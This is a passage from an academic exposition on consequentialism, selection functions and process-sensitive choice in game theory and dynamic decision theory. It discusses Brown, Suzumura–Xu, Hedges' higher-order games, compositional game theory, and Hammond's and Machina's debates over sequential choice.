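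### Restating moral theories

Moral philosophers have had a similar argument about consequentialism, the view that an act is right exactly when its consequences are the best available. Many people think some acts, such as breaking a promise, can be wrong even when they have the best consequences. In 1993 James Dreier described how to turn such a view into a form of consequentialism. You take whatever features of an act the view treats as relevant and "build them into the consequences", so that a broken promise counts as a bad consequence. Philosophers call this *consequentializing* a theory.

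Philosophers who write process into the outcomes usually aim to defend consequentialism rather than to show that it is empty. As Douglas Portmore explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the idea behind consequentialism is attractive, but utilitarianism, its best-known version, has implications that many people cannot accept. A different ranking of outcomes might keep the idea and avoid the implications. For example, Schroeder (2017), in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, describes how to restate an absolute ban on lying by having each agent assign infinite disvalue to their own lies. Dreier's *In Defense of Consequentializing* proposes that every plausible moral view has a consequentialist counterpart that agrees with it about every act.

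Campbell Brown denies that this can work for every theory. In his model, an agent i faces a finite set A of possible worlds, one for each available act, and a moral theory specifies which of them it is right to choose. Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, defines a theory as consequentialist if the right choices are always the best according to exactly one complete ranking of worlds. He proves that this is equivalent to three conditions together:

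- *Agent neutrality*: what is right to choose from A does not depend on who is choosing.
- *No moral dilemmas*: at least one choice from A is always right.
- *Dominance*: if x is right and y is wrong when both are available, then y is wrong whenever x is available.

Sen's garden-party guest, who distinguishes between taking a chair and having the host assign it, resembles the agents whom neutrality excludes. Brown's example of a view that fails neutrality is that I must not violate anyone's rights, even to prevent you from violating more of them. On this view, given a choice between a world where I violate a right and one where you do, each of us should choose the world where the other does. The condition against dilemmas requires a rule to be total. Dominance is the pairwise consistency that the route-counting driver violates.

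To show that dominance excludes real moral views, Brown considers a theory on which an act is right if it produces at least 80% as much well-being as every alternative. If three worlds contain 100, 80 and 120 units of well-being, those with 100 and 120 are right and the one with 80 is wrong. If a world with 60 units replaces the one with 120, the world with 80 becomes right, although the one with 100 is still available.

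A consequentialist could reply that how good a world is depends on what else the agent could have chosen. Brown answers that too many rankings would then be consistent with the theory. An agent only ever chooses between worlds on the same menu, so the theory does not determine how to rank worlds on different menus against each other, and there is no longer a single thing, "the good", that everyone ought to maximise. An incomplete ranking has a similar defect. If one world is worse than another only when it contains less than 80% as much well-being, the theory's verdicts do not determine whether two worlds with 100 units each are equally good or impossible to compare.

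Brown's result also depends on his assumption that an agent could face any finite set of worlds. That is why pairwise consistency is enough for him but not for the driver with two roads. He admits that the assumption is unrealistic. It is hardest to accept if worlds are complete, because each would then include what else the agent could have done, and no world could appear on two different menus. Dominance would then exclude nothing, just as maximisation excludes nothing once an outcome contains the whole context. Brown has shown that consequentialism has content if something other than the choice itself limits how finely we describe the options.

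John Broome proposed such a limit in *Weighing Goods* (1991). He held that two outcomes should count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. His example is Maurice, who would visit Rome rather than go mountaineering, and stay at home rather than visit Rome, but go mountaineering rather than stay at home. These preferences go in a circle. Maurice explains that mountaineering frightens him and sightseeing bores him, but that staying at home would be cowardly if he could have gone mountaineering. If avoiding cowardice is a good reason for a preference, staying at home after turning down mountaineering is a different outcome from staying at home after turning down Rome, and the circle disappears. Otherwise they are the same outcome, and his circular preferences are irrational.

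Broome's limit would let us distinguish a vote for the winner from a vote for the loser when the judge's reputation is at stake, but not two flights because one comes earlier in the alphabet, unless someone could give a reason to care about that. The drawback is that we have to decide which preferences are rational before we can say what the outcomes are, and choices alone can't settle that, as Sen argued about consistency. The limit is also better suited to a theory of how people should choose than to a theory of how they do choose. If a person always takes the first flight in the alphabet, an economist who wants to predict that person's choices has to take alphabetical order into account.

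### Outcomes together with opportunities

Another way to limit the enlargement is to add only one aspect of the process and state axioms for how it may matter. Suzumura and Xu do this for freedom of choice in *Characterizations of Consequentialism and Non-consequentialism*. They study people who can make judgments of the form "choosing x from the set A is better than choosing y from the set B". An outcome here is a pair (x, A), where A is the *opportunity set*, the set of options the person could have chosen.

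In the terms used here, this adds the image of p to the outcome, giving (p(x), Im(p)). It has the opposite effect from adding the move. If these pairs can be ranked in any way, the rankings can represent every total rule that is closed and context-independent, provided that we count only reachable outcomes. This includes the rule of choosing the second most expensive wine, since 30 euros can rank highest when the set is {20, 30, 40} and below 20 euros when the set is {20, 30}. But the rankings can't represent the fixed-point rule, because two votes that elect the same winner also have the same opportunity set.

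Suzumura and Xu's axioms limit how the opportunity set can matter. Three of them apply to everyone they describe:

- *Independence*: adding the same new option to both opportunity sets never changes which of two pairs is better.
- *Simple indifference*: when a person has x and could have had one other thing, it makes no difference what the other thing was.
- *Monotonicity*: having x from a larger set is at least as good as having x from a smaller set that it contains.

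Independence and simple indifference together imply that, for a given outcome, only the number of options matters. By simple indifference, choosing x from {x, y} is as good as choosing x from {x, z}. By independence, this stays true if we add the same options to both sets. So we can turn any set containing x into any other of the same size by replacing the rejected options one at a time, and choosing x remains equally good.

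Further axioms then separate four types of people. Suppose someone would rather have steak than fish if each were the only dish:

| Type | How the person ranks three meals |
|---|---|
| Extreme consequentialist | Steak as the only dish is best; fish from a menu of five and fish as the only dish are equally good |
| Strong consequentialist | Steak as the only dish, then fish from a menu of five, then fish as the only dish |
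| Strong non-consequentialist | Fish from a menu of five, then steak as the only dish, then fish as the only dish |
| Extreme non-consequentialist | Fish from a menu of five is best; steak and fish as the only dish are equally good |

The extreme consequentialist satisfies one additional axiom, which says that for each x there is some larger set from which getting x is no better than getting x as the only option. Together with the other axioms, this implies that adding options never makes getting x better. By monotonicity, adding one option to {x} cannot help, because getting x from the larger set would then be better too. By independence, adding another option to any set that contains x cannot help either. The strong non-consequentialist instead prefers getting x from {x, y} to getting y as the only option, for any different x and y, so having a choice outweighs any difference in what one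 ends up with.

Independence also rules out the wine rule. A 20-euro wine and a 30-euro wine must be ranked the same way on the menu {20, 30, 40} as on the menu {20, 30}, because the two cases differ only by an option added to both sides. All the dishes on a menu share the same opportunity set, so once the diner has sat down, independence leaves only an ordinary ranking of dishes, and the extreme non-consequentialist is indifferent between all of them. The value of having a choice affects what these people do only when they choose between menus, such as when they pick a restaurant.

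## Process-sensitive players in simultaneous games

So far, the agent's context was fixed before the agent chose. When several people choose at the same time, each person's context depends on what the others do. A judge who wants to back the winner may face two others who want the same thing, or two who want to be in the minority. To work out how such a vote can end, we need a definition of equilibrium that doesn't assume players maximise payoffs.

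### Rules of the game and rules of the players

Hedges and colleagues build a *higher-order game* from two ingredients. The first is an outcome function

q: X₁ × … × Xₙ → R,

which takes one move from each of n players and returns an outcome. The second is a selection function εᵢ for each player i. In the judges' vote, q is majority rule, and each judge's selection function describes what that judge wants.

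A *profile* x = (x₁, …, xₙ) lists one move for each player. If we hold everyone's move fixed except player i's, q becomes a function of player i's move alone. This function is player i's *unilateral context*:

pᵢ(y) = q(x with player i's move replaced by y).

The proofs below rely mainly on two facts about pᵢ. First, pᵢ(xᵢ) = q(x), because replacing a move with itself changes nothing. Second, pᵢ does not depend on xᵢ, because xᵢ is the move we replace.

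Because q and the selection functions are separate, we can change the rules of the game and keep the same players. For the couple choosing between the ballet and a football match, the husband's promise to join his wife at the ballet changes q but not their selection functions. Without the promise, they can settle on either event, but the promise rules out football because she would switch to the ballet and he would have to join her.

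We can also change one player without changing the others. *The selection monad as a CPS transformation* (2015) presents this as an advantage of selection functions, since a modeller can let a single agent care about how outcomes come about.

### Accepting the outcome and accepting one's own move

Hedges and colleagues define two kinds of equilibrium. A profile x is a *quantifier equilibrium* if every player accepts the outcome:

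q(x) ∈ {pᵢ(y) : y ∈ εᵢ(pᵢ)} for every player i.

It is a *selection equilibrium* if every player accepts their own move:

xᵢ ∈ εᵢ(pᵢ) for every player i.

Every selection equilibrium is a quantifier equilibrium. If player i accepts xᵢ, then pᵢ(xᵢ) is an accepted outcome, and pᵢ(xᵢ) is q(x).

The converse holds when every player's rule is closed, meaning that it treats moves with the same outcome alike. Suppose x is a quantifier equilibrium. Then player i accepts some move y with pᵢ(y) = q(x). Since pᵢ(xᵢ) = q(x) as well, y and xᵢ have the same outcome, so a closed rule that accepts y must also accept xᵢ.

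Argmax is closed, so the two definitions agree for players who maximise their own payoffs. Both give the ordinary *Nash equilibrium*, in which no player can gain by changing only their own move. This reveals a slip in an example from the *Framework* paper. A wife whose husband has gone to the cinema would get a payoff of 2 from either the ballet or the cinema and 0 from football. Hedges and colleagues find that she accepts the outcome of going to the ballet but not the ballet itself. That is impossible for a maximiser, who must accept both moves that yield 2.

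The definitions also agree when all three judges care only about who wins. Suppose judges 1 and 2 want A to win and judge 3 wants B. If we write the votes in order, the equilibria are AAA, AAB and BBB. BBB is an equilibrium even though two of the three judges prefer A, because neither of them can elect A by changing only their own vote.

### The three-judge vote in full

The definitions give different results when some judges want to back the winner. The table covers three panels under majority rule. On panel 1, judge 1 wants A to win, while judges 2 and 3 want to back the winner. On panel 2, all three want to back the winner. On panel 3, all three are "punks", who want to vote for the loser. The entries show which judges reject the winner or reject their own vote.

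| Votes | Winner | Panel 1: reject the winner | Panel 1: reject own vote | Panel 2: reject own vote | Panel 3: reject own vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | A | None | None | None | 1, 2, 3 |
| AAB | A | None | 3 | 3 | None |
| ABA | A | None | 2 | 2 | None |
| ABB | B | None | None | 1 | None |
| BAA | A | None | None | 1 | None |
| BAB | B | 1 | 1, 2 | 2 | None |
| BBA | B | 1 | 1, 3 | 3 | None |
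| BBB | B | None | None | None | 1, 2, 3 |

On panels 2 and 3, no judge ever rejects the winner. Counting the rows where nobody objects gives these totals:

| Panel | Quantifier equilibria | Selection equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 6 |

On panel 1, AAB is not a selection equilibrium. Judges 1 and 2 both vote for A, so judge 3's unilateral context is "always A", and the fixed-point rule accepts only a vote for A. Judge 3 therefore regrets voting for B, but still accepts a win for A. Judges 1 and 2 each face the identity, because the other two votes are split. Judge 1 accepts only A, and judge 2 accepts either vote. Since A wins and all three judges accept that outcome, AAB is a quantifier equilibrium.

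The four selection equilibria on panel 1 are the profiles in which judges 2 and 3 vote alike. Judge 1's vote then makes no difference, so judge 1 accepts either vote. Hedges and colleagues call BAA and BBB implausible because judge 1 votes against their own preferred candidate in both. Ordinary maximisation produces this oddity, as in the BBB equilibrium above.

The eights in the table of totals follow from the earlier calculation for two candidates. Under majority rule, winner-backing judges and punks both accept exactly the outcomes that their own vote can produce. When a punk's vote cannot change the winner, the punk accepts a vote for the loser, but the outcome is still the only possible winner. When the vote decides the winner, neither vote can be in the minority, so the punk accepts both votes and therefore both outcomes. The actual winner is always an outcome that a judge's vote can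 produce, so these judges never reject it. On panel 1, only judge 1 can object to a winner, and does so in two of the eight profiles.

Selection equilibrium gives sensible answers on all three panels, and Hedges and colleagues recommend it for rules that are not closed. They noticed the difference only when they used a Haskell program to check every profile for equilibrium.

The same pattern holds for larger panels. If five judges all want to back the winner, only the two unanimous profiles out of 32 are selection equilibria, because anyone in a minority could have joined the majority without changing the result. If all five are punks, the selection equilibria are the 20 profiles with a three-to-two split. In a four-to-one split, each member of the majority would rather have voted the other way.

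The count for punks depends on what they do when they cannot be in the minority. If they accepted no vote in that case, AAB would fail on panel 3, because judges 1 and 2 each cast a deciding vote. There would then be no selection equilibria, and the only quantifier equilibria would be AAA and BBB, the two profiles in which every punk has failed.

### Paying players for acceptable moves

Some games have no selection equilibrium even when every player always has an acceptable move. *Compositional Game Theory* (Ghani, Hedges et al., 2016) describes a two-player game in which each player's outcome is the other player's move. If both players follow the fixed-point rule, they are in equilibrium when their moves match. If both want to differ, they are in equilibrium when their moves differ. If the first wants to match and the second wants to differ, the game is matching pennies, and no profile satisfies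 both.

The *Framework* paper shows how to convert any game with total selection functions into an ordinary game with payoffs. We pay each player

uᵢ(x) = 1 if xᵢ ∈ εᵢ(pᵢ), and 0 otherwise.

Hedges and colleagues prove that the pure-strategy Nash equilibria of the new game are exactly the selection equilibria of the original. When player i switches moves, pᵢ stays the same, so the set of moves acceptable to player i does too. That set is never empty, so a player with a payoff of 0 can always get 1 by switching to a move in it. A profile is therefore a Nash equilibrium exactly when every player has a payoff of 1, which means that every player accepts their own move.

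The proof needs the rules to be total. Punks who accept nothing when their vote is decisive get 0 from either vote, so AAB would be a Nash equilibrium of the new game although it is not a selection equilibrium of the original. In effect, the conversion treats accepting nothing as accepting everything.

We get this payoff by applying the utility from the previous section, which takes the whole context as an input, to every player at once. It gives no information about the players, but it is useful for calculation because it lets us apply theorems about ordinary games.

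One of these is John Nash's theorem that every game with finitely many players and moves has an equilibrium if players may use *mixed strategies*, in which they choose moves at random with fixed probabilities. In matching pennies, each player chooses heads with probability 1/2. Hedges and colleagues also describe a panel where judge 1 wants A to win, judge 2 wants B to win and judge 3 wants to back the winner. If judges 1 and 2 vote for their favourites, judge 3's vote decides the result and therefore always backs the winner, so judge 3 can randomise with any probabilities.

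The conversion discards how much a player likes each outcome. On panel 1, judge 1 receives 1 at AAA, where their favourite, A, wins, and also at BBB, where A loses and judge 1 can do nothing about it. The payoff table in the *Framework* paper avoids this by giving judge 1 a payoff of 1 only when A wins, so it doesn't follow the theorem's conversion for that judge.

This loss doesn't affect equilibria without randomisation, but it can change mixed ones. Suppose the first player in matching pennies wins 3 euros if both coins show heads and 1 euro if both show tails, while the second player wins 1 euro if the coins differ. In equilibrium, the second player must choose heads with a probability h that makes heads and tails equally attractive to the first player, so 3h = 1 − h and h = 1/4. After the conversion, both kinds of match are worth 1 to the first player, and h becomes 1/2.

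Converted players maximise the probability that their own move turns out to be acceptable. This is a further assumption, because a selection function does not specify how a player trades off a likely small regret against an unlikely large one.

### A version of Nash's theorem for quantifiers

Hedges (2013), in *A generalisation of Nash's theorem with higher-order functionals*, proves that mixed equilibria exist without replacing the outcomes with 1 and 0. Each player i has a quantifier φᵢ, and in equilibrium every player accepts the outcome, so this is a result about quantifier equilibria. When players randomise, the outcome is the expected outcome. Each player compares it with what φᵢ accepts when the player considers only their own unmixed moves. The theorem requires the following conditions:

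- There are finitely many players, and each has finitely many moves.
- The outcomes belong to a space in which we can take averages and limits, such as the real numbers.
- Each quantifier is total, and some selection function attains it.
- The set of accepted outcomes is always closed and convex. Convexity means that if a player accepts two outcomes, the player also accepts every average of them.
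- Each quantifier has a *closed graph*. Suppose a sequence of contexts approaches p, the player accepts one outcome in each, and those outcomes approach r. Then the player accepts r in p.

The proof follows one that Nash gave in 1950. For each profile of mixed strategies, we take the set of all profiles in which every player responds acceptably to the others' strategies in the original profile. The conditions guarantee that each set is nonempty, closed and convex, and that the map from profiles to these sets has a closed graph. By the Kakutani–Fan–Glicksberg theorem, some profile belongs to its own set, so each player's strategy in that profile is an acceptable response to the others' strategies.

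These conditions don't separate rules that depend on process from rules that don't. Hedges gives the example of a player who accepts any outcome within a fixed distance of the one a particular move would produce. The traveller who accepts fares close to the noon flight's is such a player, and that rule satisfies every condition even though it is context-dependent. The late riser's rule also satisfies them, because the lowest fare among the later flights changes gradually as fares change.

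The rule of ordering the second most expensive wine depends only on the set of prices, but it violates the closed graph condition. If the wines cost 20, 30 and slightly more than 30 euros, the diner accepts 30. When the last two prices become equal, the second-highest price drops to 20. The agent who breaks the law only when the reward for crime exceeds 100 violates the condition for a similar reason, since the accepted payoff jumps as the reward passes 100.

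The fixed-point rule also fails, even if we represent the candidates by the numbers 0 and 1 so that we can average them. In the identity context, it accepts both numbers but not their average, 1/2, so the accepted set is not convex. We therefore need the conversion to payoffs to find mixed equilibria for the judges.

Because the theorem concerns outcomes, it can also produce equilibria that defeat a player's purpose. Suppose an honest agent can earn 50 from a job, 30 from freelance work and 80 from fraud. The quantifier accepts only 50, the best lawful payoff. Committing fraud with probability 0.4 and freelancing with probability 0.6 gives an expected payoff of 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 30 = 50, which the quantifier also accepts. The theorem guarantees an equilibrium in which the agent's expected payoff is 50, but not that the agent stays within the law.

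Hedges also considers players who each choose a number from 0 to 1 and want the average outcome. The existence theorem for this case requires each player's outcome to be a linear function of that player's own move. The average of a linear function is its value at the midpoint, so we can see without the theorem that everyone choosing 1/2 is always an equilibrium.

In the 2013 paper, Hedges gives each player a separate set of outcomes because he holds that Nash's original theorem can't be recovered otherwise. This restriction seems unnecessary, since Escardó and Oliva's rule for players with numerical payoffs satisfies all the conditions and its equilibria are the ordinary Nash equilibria. Their rule also accepts lists of payoffs that no move produces.

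### When two maximisers act as one chooser

Players who care only about outcomes can form a group whose behaviour depends on process. Imagine two children who each have a cookie and can stay awake or go to sleep. If only the older child is awake, that child takes both cookies. If only the younger child is awake, the resulting mess gets both of them into trouble, which we can count as 0 for each. Otherwise they keep one cookie each. The older child's payoff comes first:

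| | Younger awake | Younger asleep |
|---|---|---|
| **Older awake** | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Older asleep** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both are awake, neither gains by going to sleep, because the older child would lose a cookie to the mess and the younger child would lose one to the older. If both are asleep, the older child gains by waking up. So the only Nash equilibrium is for both to stay awake, although both sleeping would give the same payoffs.

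We can treat the pair as a single chooser whose moves are profiles and whose rule is to accept the Nash equilibria. Although each child's own rule is argmax, the pair's rule is not closed, because it accepts one profile and rejects another with the same outcome. Whether the pair accepts a profile depends on what would happen if one child departed from it, and this can differ between two profiles with the same outcome.

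The pair's rule can also be context-dependent. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect. Suppose both get 2 if they both cooperate and 1 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so the equilibrium outcome is (1, 1). If we exchange the outcomes of joint cooperation and joint defection, the image stays the same and defecting is still better for each player, but the equilibrium outcome becomes (2, 2).

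Adding the profile to the outcome doesn't make the pair a maximiser either. In the original dilemma, the pair accepts joint defection with (1, 1) and rejects joint cooperation with (2, 2). If we keep those payoffs but give a lone defector 0 and the other player 2, joint cooperation becomes the only equilibrium. The pair now accepts joint cooperation and rejects joint defection, though the payoffs of both profiles are unchanged. No ranking of profiles together with their outcomes can produce both choices.

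These results depend on unilateral contexts, which hold the other players' moves fixed. This matches *causal decision theory*, on which an agent considers what a move would bring about. *Evidential decision theory* instead takes into account what a move indicates about the rest of the world, including other people's moves. A speculative proposal adapts higher-order games to this second view by changing how we compute the context. If the players are exact copies of one another, player i's context becomes

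pᵢ(y) = q(y, …, y),

because one copy's choice of y is evidence that all the others choose y. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating then leads to 2 and defecting to 1, so both copies cooperate. Their rule is still argmax, and only the context has changed.

The proof that selection equilibria are quantifier equilibria relies on pᵢ(xᵢ) = q(x), which need not hold with the new contexts when the players' moves differ. The proposal also needs a way to determine the evidential context for players who are similar but not exact copies, which it does not provide.

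### Building large games from small ones

The step from two players to a pair is an operation on selection functions. If ε and δ are the two players' rules, the combined rule accepts (x, y) in the game q exactly when

x ∈ ε(q(·, y)) and y ∈ δ(q(x, ·)),

where the dot marks the move that varies. *Backward Induction for Repeated Games* (2018) calls this operation the sum of selection functions. Since the result is itself a selection function, we can combine it with a third player's rule, and so on. But this works only if we allow rules that are not closed and not total, because a pair of maximisers can violate both conditions. In matching pennies, for example, the pair accepts no unmixed profile at all.

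*Compositional game theory* develops this idea into a method for assembling large games from smaller ones. An early version, *String diagrams for game theory* (2015), represents games as diagrams and proves that the equilibria of a suitable diagram are exactly the selection equilibria of the corresponding two-player game. Ghani and colleagues then introduced the *open game*, which is a piece of a game with its surroundings left unspecified. It has a set of strategy profiles and three functions:

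- The play function determines which move follows from a strategy and an observation.
- The coplay function determines what the piece passes back to earlier parts of the game.
- The best-response function determines which strategies are acceptable responses, given what has already happened and how each move will turn out.

Two open games can be combined side by side, so that their players move simultaneously, or end to end, so that one game follows the other. Ghani and colleagues motivate open games partly by observing that two maximisers together need not maximise. Their definition allows players with any selection function, so it includes the judges.

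In one version of the theory, two open games count as the same if we can match up their strategy profiles so that everything else agrees. Ghani and colleagues point out that the prisoner's dilemma then counts as the same game as one in which a single player picks the largest of four numbers. Both have four profiles, one of which is always the best response. The comparison ignores the number of players, a consequence they avoid in a more elaborate version.

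More recently, *Category of strategic games and presheaf corresponding to solution concepts* (2026) examines when maps from the profiles of one game to those of another are compatible with Nash equilibrium. It shows that the maps must reflect the order of preference, meaning that if one translated profile ranks at least as high as another, the original profiles must rank the same way. The maps need not reach every profile of the second game. To apply this result to a judge who wants to back the winner, we would first have to rank the profiles, since the judge has no preference between the candidates.

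*A Category Theoretic Approach to Compositional Approximation in Game Theory* (Ghani, 2025) extends selection functions to approximate equilibria. A move is approximately acceptable in a context if it is exactly acceptable in some context whose outcomes all lie within distance t of the original ones. A maximiser with finitely many moves therefore accepts any move whose payoff is within 2t of the best. For example, if two moves have payoffs 10 and 9 and t is 0.5, we can lower the first payoff and raise the second until both are 9.5, so the second move is approximately acceptable.

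Ghani proves that, with finitely many moves, approximating a simultaneous game as a whole gives the same equilibria as approximating each player's rule separately. Replacing a player with a slightly different one therefore changes the whole game's equilibrium rule only slightly. The result covers every selection function, but only for games in which each player has a separate outcome, so changing one player's outcomes doesn't affect anyone else's. The three judges share a single winner, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to them.

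Approximation gives another reason to choose defaults carefully. In the whole-number version of the two-thirds game, suppose again that the other two numbers sum to 98, so that only 28 equals its own target. If the player accepts everything when there is no fixed point, every guess is approximately acceptable, however small t is, because a tiny change to the target for 28 removes the only fixed point. If the player instead accepts the nearest miss, only 27, 28 and 29 are approximately acceptable when t is 0.5.

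## Choices made in sequence

In the three-judge vote, each judge votes without seeing the others' votes. When choices are made in sequence, someone choosing later may know what happened earlier. For example, a parent who tosses a coin to decide which of two children gets a treat still has to choose whom to give it to after the coin lands. The question is whether the toss should affect that choice or only the remaining options should count.

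### Solving a tree from the end

We can draw the parent's problem as a *decision tree*. At a decision node the agent picks a branch, and at a chance node, such as the toss, each branch has a known probability. Every path ends in a consequence. The part of the tree beyond a node is a *subtree*. A *plan* specifies a branch at every decision node.

*Backward induction* solves the tree from the end. We find the best branch at each of the last decision nodes, replace that node with whatever the branch yields, and repeat until we reach the start. This saves work because each late choice becomes a small, separate problem. It also leaves out the past, since the calculation at a node uses only what comes after it.

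In *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, Lotito uses an example from the economist Peter Hammond. Someone thinking of trying an addictive drug would most like to try it and stop in time, would next prefer never to try it, and would least like to become an addict. Once they have tried it, however, they will prefer to carry on. A *myopic* person plans to stop, but changes their mind and becomes an addict. A *sophisticated* person works backwards, sees that they would not stop, and so never tries the drug.

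### Hammond's theorem

In *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (1988), Hammond used trees to argue that a rational agent must maximise expected utility. Hammond (1992), in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, restates the argument for known probabilities. It concerns a rule that accepts at least one branch at every decision node of every tree, and it makes three assumptions:

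- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule covers every finite tree that we can build from a given set of consequences.
- *Subtree consistency*: the rule accepts the same branches at a node whether we look at the whole tree or only at a subtree that contains the node.
- *Consequentialism*: if two trees offer the same set of probability distributions over consequences, acceptable behaviour leads to the same distributions in both.

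Hammond derives a complete and transitive ranking of distributions from these assumptions. The diner who orders the second most expensive wine shows why. From bottles at 20, 30 and 40 euros, the diner chooses the one at 30. Suppose the waiter first asks whether the diner wants the 40-euro bottle or a list of the other two. The same three bottles are available, so consequentialism requires the diner to end up with the 30-euro bottle again. But the diner orders the 20-euro bottle from a list of 20 and 30, and under subtree consistency, the waiter's earlier question cannot change that choice. The diner's rule therefore cannot satisfy both requirements.

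In general, if an agent choosing from a larger menu accepts any options that are also on a smaller menu within it, the agent must accept exactly those options when offered the smaller menu alone. Arrow's result then gives the ranking, because an unrestricted domain includes every finite menu.

The ranking must also satisfy *independence*. Let p, q and r be distributions, and let α be a probability above zero. In one tree, the agent reaches a choice between p and q with probability α and otherwise gets r. In another, the agent chooses at the start between the mixtures αp + (1 − α)r and αq + (1 − α)r. The same two distributions are available in both trees, so by consequentialism the agent must end up with the same ones in each. By subtree consistency, the agent chooses between p and q in the first tree as it would if that choice were the whole problem. So the agent ranks p at least as high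 as q exactly when it ranks the mixture with p at least as high as the mixture with q.

These three assumptions do not imply that an agent maximizes expected utility. An agent can satisfy them by choosing the option with the highest probability of the best consequence, using the probability of the second best only to break ties. Hammond excludes such agents with a fourth assumption, that acceptable choices vary continuously with the probabilities.

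Process drops out of the argument in two places. In a tree with a single choice and no chance nodes, the available consequences are the image of a context, so Hammond's consequentialism is the same condition as context-independence. The path already travelled drops out through subtree consistency, which Hammond calls "almost tautological" because an agent who has reached a node really does face only the subtree. (Many later writers give the name "consequentialism" to this second condition, which makes the debate harder to follow.)

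Neither assumption requires a rule to be closed. *Subtree Perfectness, Backward Induction, and Normal-Extensive Form Equivalence* (2011) points out that Hammond describes decisions as valued by their consequences, but that his formal definition is weaker. It lets a rule accept one plan and reject another with the same consequences, as long as the rule accepts some plan that leads to them. The judge who backs the winner of a two-candidate election never objects to a winner, and so satisfies Hammond's consequentialism when there is only one choice to make.

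### The parent and the coin

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, objected to subtree consistency. In his best-known example, a parent with one treat is indifferent between giving it to the elder child and giving it to the younger, but prefers a coin toss to either. This already violates independence, under which a mixture of two equally good options is exactly as good as each.

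Suppose the toss selects the elder child. If another toss is possible, the parent can again choose the elder child, the younger child or a toss. A parent who ignores the past must prefer to toss again, for the same reason as before, and must keep tossing as long as the rules permit. When no more tosses are possible, this parent is indifferent between the children and may give the treat to either, whatever the coin showed.

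Machina's answer is that the parent should count the risks that the children have already borne. Gul and Lantto (1990), in *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice*, quote his view that such risk is "gone in the sense of having been consumed", which does not make it irrelevant. To see how this works, let c be the elder child's overall chance of the treat, and let the parent value a plan at c(1 − c), a formula invented here for illustration. Giving the treat outright is worth 0 and a fair toss is worth 0.25. The parent's plan was to let the first toss decide:

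| Choice after the coin favours the elder | Value if the past doesn't count | Elder's overall chance | Value if it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over the treat | 0 | 1/2 | 0.25 |
| Toss again | 0.25 | 1/4 | 0.1875 |

Judged from the start, a second toss gives the younger child two chances to win and the elder only one. In *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, Bradley and Stefánsson likewise say that one shouldn't toss again because it would change equal chances into three quarters for the younger child and one quarter for the elder.

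The calculation depends on what the parent would have done if the coin had favoured the younger child. If the plan was to toss twice whatever happened first, then handing over the treat now would give the elder an overall chance of 3/4, and the second toss would restore equality. So a parent who counts past risks will keep to a plan, but counting them doesn't determine how many tosses to plan. If tossing is even slightly inconvenient, it is better to plan only one.

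Machina's idea also covers people who are not concerned with fairness. Suppose someone has an 11% chance of reaching a choice between a sure million dollars and a gamble that pays 5 million with probability 10/11 and otherwise nothing. The other 89% pays a million in one version and nothing in another. These are the economist Maurice Allais's famous choices, drawn as trees. Lotito reports that when people compare the overall prospects, they most commonly favour the sure million in the first version and the gamble in the second. Someone who carries out those preferences has to choose differently in identical subtrees, depending on what the 89% would have paid.

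### Rejoinders to Machina

Hammond would reply that if a fair toss matters, "received the treat after winning a fair toss" belongs in the description of the consequence. The parent's problem after the toss then differs from the original one, so subtree consistency doesn't require another toss. As before, though, adding such detail to the outcomes makes the assumptions exclude less.

Gul and Lantto keep the outcomes as they are and weaken the assumption of consequentialism. Their *weak consequentialism* lets the past matter, except when a later node offers only options that were available at the start, including one of the best. They argue that the agent then has no reason for disappointment, because a best option is still available, or for elation, because no option is new. This condition requires a second toss to be acceptable to Machina's parent, because a toss was best at the start and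 the parent again has the same options, a toss or either child. The parent refuses a second toss and so violates even the weaker condition.

They prove that weak consequentialism is equivalent to *betweenness* for agents who maximise a continuous ranking of money lotteries and prefer better chances of larger prizes. Betweenness means that if two lotteries are equally good, so is every mixture of them. Weak consequentialism is also equivalent to a condition that lets us solve a tree backwards. For example, suppose two plans for getting to work are equally good, "drive if it rains, cycle if it's sunny" and "take the bus if it rains, walk if it's sunny". Then "drive if it rains, walk if it's sunny" must be just as good, because the choice for rain shouldn't depend on the choice for sun.

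The parent breaks this condition too. "Heads for the elder, tails for the younger" and the reverse are equally good plans. But if we combine the first plan's instruction for heads with the second plan's instruction for tails, the elder child gets the treat either way, so the toss makes no difference.

Gul and Lantto suggest in a footnote that the example depends on fairness and an indivisible prize, and is perhaps less relevant to rational choice under uncertainty. That limits where the example applies but doesn't refute it, because the parent's preference seems reasonable.

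### Resolute choice

The philosopher Edward McClennen defended another way of keeping to a plan in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). A *resolute* agent adopts the plan that looks best at the start and carries it out, even if they would otherwise choose differently later. The resolute drug-taker tries the drug and then stops, which neither the myopic nor the sophisticated person manages to do.

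Machina's parent and McClennen's agent may act the same way for different reasons. After the toss, Machina's parent would still rather hand over the treat than toss again, because the parent's preferences take past risks into account. McClennen's agent may have to choose an option that ranks lower by its current standards.

The main objection is that someone who no longer wants to follow a plan may have no reason to follow it. Hammond argues that an earlier recommendation gives no reason to act at a later node unless having made the resolution itself matters, in which case the consequences should include it. The drug example makes this objection look strong. If addiction consists in preferring to carry on, it isn't clear that the person could ever have carried out the plan to try the drug and stop.

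Resolute choice is easier to defend when breaking the plan would destroy something of value. Bradley and Stefánsson describe a good that can go to one person outright or, at a small loss to the recipient, to one of two others by the toss of a coin. Before the toss, a decision maker who wants to spread the chances prefers the coin. After the toss, giving the good to the person who was left out of it would avoid the loss. A sophisticated agent who expects to switch at that point never uses the coin. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that both people in the toss, including the loser, benefited from having a chance, and that ignoring the result would take this benefit away. A decision maker who values chances can therefore expect to want to honour the result.

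They don't extend this defence to every plan. Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or green in an unknown proportion. A bet on red has a known chance of 1/3, which is why many people like it. If you then learn that the ball isn't green, the chance of red could be anything from 1/3 to 1. The reason for the plan was that the chance was known, and it no longer is, so keeping to the bet out of resolve would mean ignoring relevant information.

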